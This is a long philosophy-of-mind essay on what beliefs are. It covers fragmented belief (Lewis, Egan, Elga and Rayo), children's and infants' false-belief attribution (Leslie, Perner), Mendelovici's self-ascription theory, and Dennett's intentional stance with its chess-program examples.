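Ana opens the fridge and reaches round the milk to get the bottle. Her reason is that the milk is in the way. Her visual system has computed which object is nearer, partly from the mismatch between the images in her two eyes. This helps explain how she can see that the milk is in the way, but the mismatch is not her reason for reaching round it.

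Philosophers describe this using Daniel Dennett's distinction between personal and subpersonal explanations. A *personal* explanation cites what the person sees, wants, believes or does. A *subpersonal* explanation cites what happens in the parts of her that make these things possible. Ben's remark that Ana wants a beer is a personal explanation, so if he is talking about an inner representation, it must be one we can count as hers.

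Any representation in Ana's brain is a state of some part of her. This seems to be a problem for representationalists, but a state in a small part of her brain can still be available to most of what she does. A representation of the bottle would belong to the process that steers Ana's eyes if only that process could use it, but we would have a good reason to call it Ana's if her planning, her inferences and her answers to questions could all use it. "Available to Ana as a whole" can't mean that an inner Ana consults the representation, since we would then have to explain how the inner Ana believes anything.

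### Lewis in Princeton

If a belief has to be available for everything a person does, hardly anyone has beliefs. David Lewis gave himself as an example in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel, where "roughly" meant to within 20 degrees. The three claims can't all be true, because a street and a railway running in those directions would be at least 50 degrees from parallel.

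Lewis explained that his system of beliefs had broken into overlapping *fragments*, which came into action in different situations. The belief about the street was in one fragment, F₁, and the belief about the railway was in another, F₂. Both contained the belief that the two were parallel. His rule for the whole system was that

p is true according to his beliefs if and only if p is true according to F₁ or p is true according to F₂.

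Each of the three claims passes, but their conjunction doesn't, because it is not true according to either fragment. Although classical logic permits anyone to infer everything from a contradiction, Lewis did not end up believing everything, because he did not combine claims from different fragments in his reasoning. Once he put the fragments together, he immediately changed his beliefs and decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

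Saying that Lewis had one inconsistent set of beliefs would miss a pattern in how he acted, which Egan (2021) illustrates in *Fragmented Models of Belief* by adding some behaviour to the case. Suppose that when someone asked Lewis the way north, he pointed at right angles to the street if he was on Nassau Street, and along the track if he was on the train. In each place he acted on a coherent picture of the town, though the two pictures differed, and he never acted as if Princeton were geometrically impossible. Frank Ramsey called belief a map by which we steer, and Egan, following Seth Yalcin, suggests that we think instead of an atlas from which we select maps.

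Most fragmentation doesn't involve inconsistency. A friend of Egan's was watching a film at home when a storm cut off the power, so the friend went upstairs to check email on the computer. We wouldn't want to say that the friend didn't know computers need electricity. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe Jack, who can't remember who lives in apartment 23-H. But if someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. They compare his memory to a phone book sorted by name, which contains the same listings as one sorted by number but is almost useless for finding out whose number you have.

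They represent this with an *access table*, which lists the situations in which a person has to make a choice and the information available to the person in each. Jack's table lists the information about Beatrice Ogden for when he hears her name and has to give her apartment number, but not for when he hears the number and has to give a name.

### How much integration?

Lewis's beliefs failed to combine, much as Ana's contraction rule failed to combine with her belief about Chomsky. Lewis believed that the street ran east–west and that the railway ran north–south, but he didn't conclude that they weren't parallel. If Ana's failure shows that she didn't believe the rule, why doesn't Lewis's failure show that he didn't believe the railway ran north–south?

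The best answer seems to be that Lewis's belief was available for many other purposes. He could have used it to work out where the sun would be from his seat on the train, or to explain the route to a visitor. It was also only temporarily cut off from his belief about the street, and he could put the two together without learning any new fact about the railway. By contrast, Ana could think about Chomsky all week without the rule in her language faculty affecting her thoughts, and she had to acquire a separate belief in the rule before she could reason with it.

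So the integration condition can't require a state to be available for every task, or the proposal would imply that Jack has no belief about where his neighbour lives. It also can't just require more than one use, because the contraction rule might help Ana to speak, to understand others and to judge whether sentences are grammatical. But all these uses concern language, and she doesn't gain new uses for the rule when she learns something new about the fridge or Chomsky.

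If we make integration relative to a purpose, believing becomes too easy. This describes Jack well: he believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H for the purpose of addressing a letter but not for the purpose of greeting her at her door. But Elga and Rayo can use the same kind of access table to describe D.F., a patient who could not say how a slot was tilted, or turn a card to match it, but who immediately turned the card correctly when she put it through the slot. If having the information for some purpose were enough for belief, D.F. would believe that the slot was diagonal, and Ana would believe the contraction rule for the purpose of speaking. Elga and Rayo therefore reject this definition of belief. They suggest ascribing a belief to a fragmented person if her access table predicts enough of the dispositions that people associate with that belief.

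Norby takes this worry further in *Against fragmentation*. Suppose you tell a friend that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat. Your friend knows that the tooth isn't gold, but accepts that it is for the sake of the conversation and talks as if it were. If believing something only requires acting as if it were true in some circumstances, we can't distinguish your friend's acceptance from belief. Norby also argues that explaining what someone does by saying that a fragment was "active" is trivial if this only means that the beliefs in it were guiding her at the time.

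Norby seems right that purposes alone can't tell us what belief is, but the triviality objection has less force if fragments correspond to something we can identify independently. Egan reports that *The Fragmentation of Belief* (Bendaña and Mandelbaum 2021) ties fragments to the way the mind stores information. This view needs evidence about storage, which Norby thinks will be hard to find. Memories in a single system can have quite different retrieval cues, so a picture of an octopus may bring back what you know about octopuses and nothing you know about spiders. A representationalist could reply that this is still a fact about stored representations, and give up the idea that they come in neat fragments.

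That leaves the view that integration is a matter of degree, and Fred Dretske held something like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his discussion of marine bacteria whose internal magnets, in the northern hemisphere, steer them down towards water with little oxygen. On Dretske's account, the magnets represent the direction of safer water, but a bacterium has no beliefs because it lacks an integrated array of representational systems shaped partly by learning. He regarded how rich the array must be as a question of where to draw a verbal boundary.

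If integration comes in degrees, there will sometimes be no definite answer to whether a person believes something. Egan adapts a case from Robert Stalnaker in which Ron plays excellent chess but gives his classmates sincere, terrible advice. The principles that explain his moves guide him through a huge variety of positions, but he can't use them to help anyone else, so it is unclear whether he believes them. A representationalist can say that Ron has the relevant representations, but that they are less fully his beliefs than they would be if he could also use them when he talks. On this proposal there is no sharp line between believing and not believing, but most of our words for mental states have no sharp boundaries either.

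Egan thinks more integration isn't always better, because people sometimes form beliefs in unreliable ways, and a false belief does less damage if it can't spread through the whole system. It also makes sense for someone driving around Baltimore not to use everything she believes about New Brunswick. But there must be some limit on how divided a single believer can be. Egan mentions the possibility that one agent is present in a body by day and another at night. If the fragments were that separate, we would have to decide whose beliefs we were describing, and he says it isn't easy to say at what point that happens.

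### Could integration do the work without explicit representation?

Access tables allow for a more radical suggestion. Elga and Rayo point out that a person can have information available without having already represented it explicitly. They borrow an analogy from Rohit Parikh, in which a customer who wants a book quickly doesn't care whether the shop has it in a warehouse or prints it to order. Similarly, Ben may not care whether Ana had already represented the information that there is beer in the fridge. He can predict what she will do as long as that information is available to her for planning, inference and conversation.

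Tacit beliefs, such as Ana's belief that there are fewer than 12 planets, make this suggestion attractive, because she can use them in any reasoning to which they are relevant. So a state of information can be fully integrated without having a separate representation, and we still call it a belief. If so, our everyday ascriptions of belief seem to depend on integration rather than explicit storage.

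But integration itself needs explaining. Suppose Ben phones Ana to say that he has drunk the last beer. Because of this one sentence, she drops her plan to go to the fridge, adds beer to the shopping list and tells her sister that there is none left. We should expect these changes if the processes behind them all use one state and that state has changed. If Ana had only a collection of separate dispositions, it would be surprising if they all changed together. An access table records the pattern, but Elga and Rayo deliberately leave open what produces it, so the same table could describe creatures with very different minds.

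Still, the argument suggests only that some common state lies behind Ana's dispositions about beer, which is less than representationalists would like. That state could be a sentence about the fridge, or part of a larger map of the kitchen from which she works out answers as questions come up. Evans himself preferred to describe the structure of thought in terms of a thinker's abilities, without supposing that each thought is made of separate inner elements. To show that Ana's belief is an explicit representation in the storage sense, we would have to interfere with a state in her, as with the sentences on Stich's imaginary screen, and find that what she does about the beer changes while most of her other beliefs stay the same.

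## What people represent when they attribute a belief

Suppose Ben drank the last beer this afternoon and hasn't told Ana. When she gets up, he tells a visitor, "She thinks there's beer in the fridge." Ben has to represent the fridge as empty, represent it as having beer in it according to Ana, and keep the two apart. Whether he must also suppose that there is a representation *inside* Ana is a further question. Much of the evidence on what people represent when they attribute beliefs comes from small children, who learn to make attributions like Ben's in their first few years.

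### The banana and the telephone

A mother talks into a banana, then hands it to her two-year-old and says, "The telephone is ringing." The child doesn't become confused about bananas, or about what "telephone" means. Leslie (1994), in *Pretending and believing*, thinks that this is because the child forms a special kind of mental representation, which he calls a metarepresentation or *M-representation*. It has four parts:

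- an agent (mother);
- an attitude (pretends);
- an anchor, which is some real thing in the situation (this banana);
- a description ("it is a telephone").

If we replace "pretends" with "believes", the same structure represents a mother who has mistaken the banana for a telephone.

The child has to keep the pretend description separate from what she believes about the world, or she might conclude that some telephones are good to eat. Leslie calls this *decoupling* and compares it to reported speech. "The empty cup is full" is a contradiction, but "I pretend that the empty cup is full" is not. There is a contradiction again in "I pretend that the cup is both empty and full". On Leslie's account, the mind looks for contradictions within the pretence and within the real situation, but not between them.

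Leslie tested ten children aged 26 to 36 months by playing a game with toy animals. The child and the experimenter pretended to fill two empty cups from a bottle, and the experimenter turned one of them upside down. All ten could then say which cup was "full" and which was "empty". When the experimenter scooped a cup through a pretend bath made of toy bricks and asked what was in it, nine said it was water. So two-year-olds can work out what follows from someone else's pretence, using what they know about real liquids.

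The experiment doesn't show that the children represented the experimenter's *attitude*, because they could have kept one description of the table and another of the game without thinking of anyone as pretending. The psychologist Josef Perner has similarly suggested that a young child understands a person who pretends that p as someone who acts as if p were true. Leslie replies that we could say the same of older children who understand false beliefs, since someone with a false belief also acts as if it were true. He also asks how a child could think that an imaginary telephone makes her mother do anything, unless the child relates her mother to the telephone by some attitude.

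Perner sets a higher standard for metarepresentation. For him, a child has the concept of belief only when she understands that people act on representations of the world, which can be wrong, and so understands representation *as* representation. Leslie thinks this treats two ideas as one. A child might understand that beliefs have contents that can be true or false, or that they have a particular form, as a picture of a cat on a mat differs in form from a sentence about it. Only someone with the second idea thinks of beliefs as inner representations, as cognitive scientists do.

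### How much of an attitude is explicit

Dienes and Perner's levels of explicitness also apply to a person's own knowledge. *The metacognitive implications of the implicit-explicit distinction* restates their theory and connects it with consciousness. Suppose an experimenter flashes the word "butter" on a screen. At the lowest level, a viewer represents only the meaning *butter*, without representing what has that meaning. At the next level, she represents that the word in front of her means butter. She may also represent that this is a *fact* rather than something she is imagining. Finally, she may represent that *she sees* that the word means butter, which makes both the attitude and its holder explicit. Anything she leaves out can still be implicit in how she uses the information, since she can treat something as a fact without representing that it is one.

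Dienes and Perner think that children begin to represent factuality explicitly at about 18 months, roughly when they begin to pretend. *A developmental theory of implicit and explicit knowledge?* (1999) objects that their levels of explicitness don't fit what we know about the development of early mindreading.

Currie (1999), in *Is factuality a matter of content?*, makes the more basic objection that no concept can settle whether a thought is factual or fictional. An actor who says on stage "It is a fact that the king is dead" is still acting, because the words "It is a fact that" are part of the play. A child could also imagine that it is a fact that the banana is a telephone. Currie seems to be right. Whether someone takes a content to be real must depend at least partly on what she does with it, as the role condition implies.

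### Where Sally will look

In the standard *false-belief task*, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Ann moves the marble to a box. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it when she comes back. Children who say "in the basket" have answered from Sally's point of view, while younger children tend to say "in the box", where the marble really is.

In the *deceptive-box task*, a child sees a tube of sweets, says that there are sweets in it, and then finds that it holds pencils. The experimenter asks her what another child will think is inside, or what she thought was inside before she opened it. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, reports that at around four, most children can distinguish their own true belief from someone else's false one and from their own earlier false one. The exact age varies between cultures.

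Three-year-olds might fail false-belief tasks because they lack the concept of belief or because the tasks are hard in other ways. Leslie thinks they have the concept. Since beliefs are supposed to be true, a child reasonably assumes that Sally's belief matches the facts, and has to suppress this assumption to answer correctly. In one study, three-year-olds found the task just as hard when Sally's belief was incomplete but true, so the difficulty can't come only from the belief being false.

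Surian and Leslie tried to make it easier for children to set that assumption aside. In their story, Sally leaves three sharp pencils and a broken one. While she is in the next room, Ann sharpens the broken pencil and breaks the other three. Sally then calls out for her favourite pencil and adds that it's broken. Of the three-year-olds, 48% chose the pencil that was now sharp, which is the one Sally must have meant. When Sally had watched Ann do all this, only about 20% chose it. Simply liking the odd one out wouldn't explain this difference, because the sharp pencil was the odd one out in both versions. It seems that some three-year-olds can use a false belief if the story gives them a reason to think about it, though about half still chose wrongly.

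Leslie also cites a version of the task with a camera. The experimenter photographs an object, moves it, and asks where it is in the photograph. Three-year-olds tend to fail this too. In the studies he reports, autistic children passed the photograph task but failed the one about belief. A child could pass the photograph task without understanding misrepresentation, which is the part Perner cares about, because an old photograph of a marble in a basket correctly shows where the marble was, whereas Sally is wrong about where it is now. The results therefore don't establish that people can understand representations in general without understanding belief.

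A child can represent the content of someone's belief without understanding the person's attitude to it. Perner (1994), in *The Necessity and Impossibility of Simulation*, describes a story in which John puts some chocolates on the top shelf and leaves, and someone else moves them to the bottom shelf. Perner and a colleague tested 30 children aged from 4 years 8 months to 5 years 5 months. 70% of the children correctly predicted where John would say the chocolates were, but only 33% realised that he would say "yes" if someone asked him whether he *knew* where they were.

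Perner uses this result against the theory that we understand other people by *simulation*, or imagining ourselves in their place. A child who imagined being John should find both questions about equally easy. (Some of the children may have misunderstood the question about knowing and answered whether John *did* know.) Perner also argues, independently of the experiment, that Ben can't work out whether Ana believes there is beer in the fridge, knows it or is only pretending just by imagining that the beer is there. So even if Ben uses simulation to work out the content of Ana's belief, he has to represent her attitude separately.

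### What infants seem to track

Until the 2000s, the evidence suggested that children begin to attribute false beliefs at around four. Then psychologists started to measure where infants look, and for how long, as an actor searches for something. Airenti (2015), in *Theory of mind*, describes the resulting puzzle. Fifteen-month-olds seem to expect people to act on false beliefs, but three-year-olds answer incorrectly when asked what someone with a false belief will do.

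Some of this evidence has been hard to replicate. Victoria Southgate and colleagues reported that two-year-olds looked in advance at the place where an actor with a false belief would search. *Evaluative contexts facilitate implicit mentalizing* reviews later attempts to repeat this, many of which failed. Louisa Kulke and colleagues ran several studies using two similar kinds of false-belief trial. In one study, they found the effect in every age group on one kind of trial, but only in young adults on the other. In another, they found it on only one kind, and in the rest they didn't find it in children or adults. It is hard to conclude much about infants from a method that doesn't reliably work on adults, who certainly have the concept of belief.

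Other methods have given more positive results. *Seeing the World From Others' Perspective* reports that another person's belief about what an object was affected how long 14-month-olds searched for it in a box. In *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory*, nine-month-olds' pupils widened when an object appeared where it really was, if an actor had falsely believed it was somewhere else. Wider pupils suggest surprise, so the infants seem to have expected the object to be where the actor thought it was.

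The infants seem to have mixed up the actor's view with their own. If they had been attributing a belief to the actor, they should have expected the actor to be wrong and the object to be where they had last seen it. Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020), in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, found something similar in 16-month-olds, using a task based on how long infants look at unexpected events. Infants who had seen one person acquire a belief about an object's location expected a newcomer to share it, although the newcomer had seen nothing.

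If these results are right, the infants represented something like the description in Leslie's M-representation without tying it to the right agent. This would be a much simpler achievement than Ben's, and it fits some of the other explanations psychologists have offered. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* lists several, including that infants follow a rule such as "people go to where they last saw something", and that they *register* what someone has encountered without representing it as a belief. The same paper gives the opposite explanation, that infants understand belief as richly as adults do but the spoken tasks demand too much of them. The evidence doesn't rule this out, but the results with the newcomer are hard to reconcile with it.

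### Why desire seems to come first

Burnside and colleagues contrast their finding with earlier studies of goals and preferences, which found that by nine months, infants don't assume that one person will want what another does. So infants connect goals with particular people well before there is good evidence that they do the same with beliefs.

Jerry Fodor also puts desire first in explaining why three-year-olds fail false-belief tasks. In his model, as Leslie describes it, a three-year-old predicts what people will do from what they want, and considers their beliefs only if those desires leave more than one possibility. Sally wants the marble and the marble is in the box, so the child predicts that she will go to the box. The story of the broken pencils supports this to some extent. But Leslie points out that three-year-olds do no better when an experimenter asks directly where Sally *thinks*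 the marble is, a question that presumably makes them consider her belief.

Johannes Roessler and Perner offer a different explanation, which Curry summarises. Young children already understand that people act for reasons, but they take these reasons to be facts about the world. If Sally wants the marble, the fact that it is in the box is a good reason for her to go there. To attribute a false belief, the child has to understand Sally's reasons from *her* perspective. This may be why desire is easier to attribute than belief. An infant can understand that someone is after a ball by relating the person to the ball, without representing how the person might misrepresent it.

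Early attributions of desire therefore don't show that infants credit people with inner representations of what they want, and passing a false-belief task doesn't show this about four-year-olds. As Leslie argues, a child passes by distinguishing what is true from what is true according to Sally, which requires a grasp of content but no view about its form or where it is stored. The tests also measure whether a child has the concept of belief rather than whether she has beliefs, since a three-year-old who fails can still fetch her own marble from where she left it.

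### Do ascribers claim that beliefs are inner causes?

Adults might add something to the child's concept. Ben might think of Ana's belief as a part of her mental machinery that helped make her start walking. Many philosophers and psychologists assume that people think of beliefs this way, but Curry looked for evidence that they do and found none.

Curry's argument relies on distinguishing two kinds of cause. Ana's walk *depends* on her belief if she would have stayed on the sofa without it. Her belief *produces* the walk if it is a working part of the process that generated the walk. Gilbert Ryle thought that when we ascribe beliefs to someone, we describe a pattern in how they act, think and feel. He could accept that Ana's walk depends on her belief. For him, a belief explains an action in the way that brittleness explains why a glass broke.

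The research on mindreading doesn't decide between these readings, because nobody designed it to. Children who pass false-belief tasks also tend to be better at reasoning about what would have happened if things had been different, but that kind of reasoning is about what depends on what. Studies of explanation favor Ryle somewhat more. Bertram Malle found that people explain intentional actions mainly by the agent's reasons, and explain accidents more mechanically. Tania Lombrozo asked people to rate how much each of two agents had caused an outcome. When both had acted intentionally and the outcome depended on both, people gave them similar ratings, even though a physical process connected only one of them to the outcome.

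Lombrozo's result is only indirect evidence, though, because it concerns the link between an agent and an outcome, while the dispute is about the link between a belief and an action. People could ignore mechanisms in the first case and still assume one in the second. Curry accepts that people may sometimes refer to inner causes when they ascribe beliefs, and claims only that nobody has shown that they do.

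Curry most needs to answer Davidson's argument that only a causal "because" can distinguish the reason someone acted on from other reasons she had. Curry answers that the two reasons go with different actions, walking over for a beer and walking over to check the oven, even if these would look the same on film. But this doesn't explain what makes Ana's walk one and not the other, and, as before, what she would have done in other circumstances may not settle it. We may therefore still learn something about action from Davidson's argument, but it doesn't follow that Ben has any view about mechanisms when he says what Ana thinks.

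This is a problem for the proposal that people who ascribe a belief are *claiming* that there is an explicit representation. Representationalists could still say that Ben means to pick out whatever in Ana explains the pattern, but they would need evidence that he does. They could, for example, ask people whether they would take back an ascription if they learned that no state inside the person had the ascribed content.

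### Ascribing beliefs to oneself

If people can ascribe a belief without having an opinion about internal mechanisms, perhaps they can also have a belief without those mechanisms. In *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, Mendelovici argues that we have most of our beliefs because we ascribe them to ourselves.

Mendelovici starts from the view that the most basic kind of content comes from conscious experience. But very little is in consciousness at once. When you think that George is a bachelor, you may be conscious only of the sound of the word and a vague sense of its meaning. And you have countless beliefs that you aren't thinking about at all. The argument for explaining these thoughts and beliefs by self-ascription, which *Propositional Attitudes as Self-Ascriptions* sets out in more detail, goes roughly like this.

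1. Ascribing a content to something is enough to make it represent that content *for the ascriber*. A stop sign means "stop" because we accept that it does, and if you say that the salt shaker is the getaway car, then for you it represents the car.
2. We ascribe contents to our own thoughts. If someone asked what you meant by "bachelor", you would say "unmarried man". Being disposed to give that answer after enough reflection counts as ascribing the fuller content, even if nobody asks.
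3. We also ascribe contents to ourselves as a whole, as we might find a moral in a novel that no single sentence of it states. You are disposed to accept that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris as something you believe, so you believe it.
4. Nothing besides consciousness and ascription can give a mental state content. So any beliefs that go beyond what is in consciousness must be self-ascribed.

Mendelovici also agrees with Pearce that believing and desiring differ in what we represent, so we can ascribe the attitude to ourselves along with the content. Beliefs are therefore a kind of fiction that makes itself true. We can still be wrong about them, because what counts is what we would accept after enough reflection, which might differ from a hasty answer.

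The theory has several attractions. It easily explains tacit beliefs, such as Ana's belief that there are fewer than 12 planets, because she would accept this as her view as soon as it came up, whether or not she had stored it. It also explains why Ben can't give Ana a belief by ascribing one to her, since she then has that content only for him. And it ensures that we can recognise our beliefs as our own. Otherwise, Mendelovici argues, we could deserve blame for beliefs that are completely foreign to us.

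The argument depends heavily on step 4, however. On a causal or teleological theory of content, the history or function of a state in Ana can make it mean that there is beer in the fridge, whatever she would say about herself. Mendelovici thinks that such states may exist and play an important role, but that they don't represent anything in the relevant sense.

### Infants, animals and beliefs that people deny

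Mendelovici doesn't discuss infants, but they seem to be the hardest case. If a three-year-old sees the tube, says "sweets" and reaches for it, we would normally say she believes there are sweets inside. But if believing this requires her to think of it as one of her *beliefs*, and she doesn't yet have the concept of belief, then she doesn't believe it. Leslie might say that she does have the concept, but that is much harder to defend for a nine-month-old.

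Self-ascription could be less demanding than this, but it would then be much less distinctive. Mendelovici suggests that accepting a content may be the default, so that simply representing that there are sweets in the tube is already taking it to be true. Perhaps the child believes this if she is merely disposed to accept it when it comes to mind. The theory would then say that to believe something is to be disposed to accept it, which is close to dispositionalism with a single disposition. The child also wouldn't be ascribing anything to *herself*, which was supposed to give her belief its content.

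Mendelovici says that insects presumably aren't conscious and so have no genuine beliefs, and that the same goes for artificial systems if they aren't conscious. Both can still have what Mendelovici calls *trait-beliefs*, which are patterns of disposition, and *internal-state-beliefs*, which are inner states with the right causal role. Ana's dog is presumably conscious, so it can represent things in experience. But if it never takes any content to be its own, its expectation that she will go to the fridge at nine would also be a belief only in one of these lesser senses.

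Mendelovici gives the same account of beliefs that people deny having. An employer may sincerely say that two groups are equally able and yet keep overlooking applicants from one of them. On this view, she doesn't believe that those applicants are worse, but she may have a trait-belief that they are, and she is still responsible for what she does. Similarly, if a driver has a sudden urge to swerve off the road and would never accept it as hers, the urge isn't one of her standing desires. This seems right about the driver, whose urge is isolated from everything else she wants. It is less convincing about the employer if her low opinion of the applicants affects which letters she reads, what she remembers from interviews and whom she recommends. A state with that much influence on her reasoning looks like one of her beliefs, even if she would be ashamed to admit it.

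It is also unclear what self-ascribed beliefs explain. Ana walks to the fridge while arguing with her sister on the phone. If someone asked, she would say there is beer in the fridge, but nobody asks, and her disposition to say so doesn't cause her to walk there. Presumably some state in her explains both the walk and what she would say. Mendelovici can accept this and call that state an internal-state-belief. But when Ben tells the visitor why Ana got up, he wants to explain the walk, and for that, the state or pattern behind it seems more important than whether Ana would recognise it as hers.

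## The intentional stance: attitudes as patterns in behaviour

Representationalists think that a state inside Ana with the right content explains both why she walks to the fridge for a beer and what she would say about it if asked. Daniel Dennett thinks that a pattern in her behaviour is enough to make her a believer, and that the pattern could exist even if her brain contained no separate state about beer.

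### Three ways to predict a chess computer

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) introduced the idea with a chess-playing computer. Suppose you are playing against one and have just attacked its queen with your bishop. You can try to predict its next move in three ways.

From the *physical stance*, you predict the computer's move using the laws of nature and the present state of its hardware. You would trace the effects of your last keystroke through the circuits until a move appeared on the screen. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. People mostly take the physical stance towards a computer when something has gone wrong, for example to predict that it won't make a move because it isn't plugged in.

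From the *design stance*, you ignore the chess computer's hardware and assume that every part does its job. If you have the program, you can predict the next move by following the instructions by hand. For example, it might list the legal moves, score each one and pick the highest. Your prediction will fail if a component breaks.

From the *intentional stance*, you ignore the program as well. You assume that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will make the most sensible move. If the queen has only one safe square, you expect it to go there. This prediction can fail even when every part is working, because the program may be badly written. If it misses attacks along long diagonals, you can predict from the design stance that the computer is about to lose its queen, while from the intentional stance you would wrongly expect a retreat.

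The intentional stance is the riskiest of the three, but it is often the only practical one. According to Dennett, the best chess computers of 1971 were already so complex that even their designers could not predict their moves from the program. He also thought we can switch stances freely, playing against the computer from the intentional stance and repairing it from the physical one.

At that time he left open whether the computer really had beliefs. He claimed only that we can predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs to it, and that the predictions would be the same if we called the beliefs "belief-analogues". In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) made the much stronger claim that if we can reliably predict a great many things about a system from the intentional stance, that system is a believer in the fullest sense. To believe that p is to be such a system, one whose most predictive interpretation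 includes the belief that p.

### The procedure

Ben probably doesn't notice that he follows a method when he predicts what Ana will do. Dennett describes the method roughly as follows.

1. Ben decides to treat Ana as a rational agent.
2. He works out what she ought to believe. The main rule is to ascribe every truth that is relevant to her interests and that her experience has made available to her. She put a bottle in the fridge on Monday, so she believes it is there. She has also had every chance to count the kitchen tiles, but she doesn't care how many there are, so Ben ascribes no belief about that.
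3. He works out what she ought to want. He can start with things that nearly everyone wants, such as food, comfort and the absence of pain, and add whatever she believes is the best way to get them.
4. He works out what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do, and predicts that Ana will do it.
5. If she does something else, he revises. He first supposes that she missed some information or has different priorities, and he questions her rationality only if that doesn't help.

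"Ought" here refers to what it would be rational for someone in Ana's position to believe or want, not to what would be morally right.

Under the rule in step 2, we ascribe only true beliefs, so a false belief needs a special explanation, which usually starts from true beliefs. If Ben drank the beer this afternoon, he can explain Ana's false belief that there is still beer in the fridge by her true beliefs that she put a bottle there and that nobody normally takes her beer.

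Language lets us ascribe much more specific attitudes. If Ana asks for a two-egg omelette with mushrooms, Ben can ascribe a desire for exactly that, which he could never have done just by watching her look for food. But Dennett points out that we often have to say something more precise than what we had in mind. He imagines a customer who orders baked beans and then has to tell the waiter how many. He thinks this is one reason beliefs and desires seem so much like sentences stored in the head. If he is right, the parallel between reports of thought and reports of speech is even weaker evidence for inner sentences, since some of the precision comes from the reports.

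The procedure can also be applied to things that plainly have no beliefs. In Dennett's example, we could ascribe to a lectern the belief that it is at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there above all else. These ascriptions correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett does not count the lectern as a believer, because we already knew it would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit. The ascriptions have to predict something we could not have predicted as easily without them.

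### Real patterns and useful fictions

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that beliefs are real because there is a real pattern in what believers do. He counts a pattern in some data as real if the data have a description that is shorter than a list of every item. Some of his earlier words suggest instead that it might merely be useful to talk as if Ana had beliefs. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his 1987 sketch of a view on which, "strictly speaking", there are no beliefs, although we can't in practice manage without the word.

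His example is a grid of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on. It takes 900 bits to send the grid to someone dot by dot, but the rule is much shorter. If the printer has added some stray dots, you can send the rule and a list of exceptions. Ten bits are enough to pick out any one of the 900 dots. So if stating the rule takes 100 bits and there are e exceptions, this method is more efficient as long as

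100 + 10e < 900,

that is, as long as there are fewer than 80 exceptions. (Cleverer codes can cope with more.) With enough stray dots, no code based on the rule will save anything, and then the pattern is no longer there. Nobody has to notice a pattern for it to be real. If you wrote the same dots as a string of base-16 digits, the string would look random to most people, but the shorter description would still exist.

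Dennett moves from patterns of dots to beliefs using the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell will be on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, stay as it was if exactly two are, and otherwise be off. Mathematicians have proved that a huge arrangement of these cells could work as a general-purpose computer, so it could play chess. You could predict this computer perfectly by applying the rule to a few trillion cells for a few hundred thousand ticks. Or you could work out white's best move and which cells would stand for it. The second method is riskier, since the program may play badly and stray cells may wreck the computer, but you could do most of it in your head.

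Dennett denies that beliefs are useful fictions, meaning simplifications that a fuller account would replace. For example, we can calculate the pull between the Earth and the Moon as if each were a single point, but taking their shapes into account gives a better answer. In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines Martians who can predict the movement of every particle on Wall Street without thinking of anyone as a believer. They know exactly how a broker's fingers will move when he orders 500 shares in General Motors. But they may not realise that he could have moved his fingers differently, or that another broker could have placed the order, with almost the same effect on the market. If so, they have missed a fact about Wall Street that remains true even though their physics is perfect.

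Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. You won't find a person's centre of gravity by cutting them open, but it isn't a fiction either. He contrasts it with his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost. This point is just as well defined, but no one has any use for it, while centres of gravity help us understand how things move. Similarly, he says, astrologers have an elaborate system of patterns, but you would lose money if you bet on their predictions.

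He also thinks that these patterns can be causes. A "Free Lunch" sign will draw more people into a restaurant in New York than in Tokyo. The difference is explained by what passers-by believe after seeing the sign, and changing the colour of the letters would matter far less than changing whether passers-by understand the words. This is a good answer to the objection that patterns have no effects, but it only shows that what people do *depends* on what they believe. It doesn't help us decide whether Ana got up because of the beer or because of the oven.

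A more surprising consequence, Dennett thinks, is that there may be no fact about which of two conflicting interpretations gives a person's real beliefs. Suppose Brown and Jones each have a simple interpretation of a woman called Ella. Over the years, both interpretations predict her behaviour about equally well, but they sometimes disagree, and each man treats his own failed predictions as noise. They might even disagree about whether she will take her own life. Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which interpretation is right even after we know what she did.

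That is hard to accept if something inside Ella could settle the matter. Suppose we found separate states in her brain that matched Brown's interpretation but not Jones's, and that changing one of them changed her behaviour as Brown would expect. It would be odd to insist that Jones's interpretation was just as good. Dennett himself says that this kind of indeterminacy is possible only if Fodor is wrong about what produces the pattern, so he can't use it as an independent argument against Fodor.

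### The program that brings its queen out early

Dennett's best-known example of an attitude without a representation is a chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description came from a programmer and could be useful to an opponent, although the program stores no such instruction. Chandler (2000) summarises Robert Cummins's suggestion for how this could happen in *On Being Inexplicit*.

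1. The program prefers to move its less valuable pieces.
2. It also prefers aggressive moves.
3. Early in the game, the less valuable pieces can rarely make aggressive moves.
4. The queen can, so it tends to come out early.

Fodor replies that a system must explicitly represent the data it works on, but not the rules it follows. The chess program has to represent where the pieces are and which moves it is evaluating, but its tendency to move its queen early is only a feature of how it operates.

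In 1895, Lewis Carroll pointed out a good reason to let some rules be implicit. If a system had to represent every rule before following it, it would need a further rule for applying the first, another for applying that one, and so on. Fodor's requirement also blocks some silly ascriptions, such as the claim that planets know Kepler's laws. Chandler explains that Fodor can deny this because no state of a planet represents those laws and helps to make it move.

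But the line between rules and data isn't firm enough to support this reply. A programmer could store the queen's value, nine points, in a table or build the same number into the program's instructions, and the program would play exactly the same chess. On Fodor's view, only the version with the table explicitly represents what the queen is worth. Representationalists can accept this, but then nobody could tell whether the program had the belief by playing against it, even though we normally find out what people think by playing against them and living with them.

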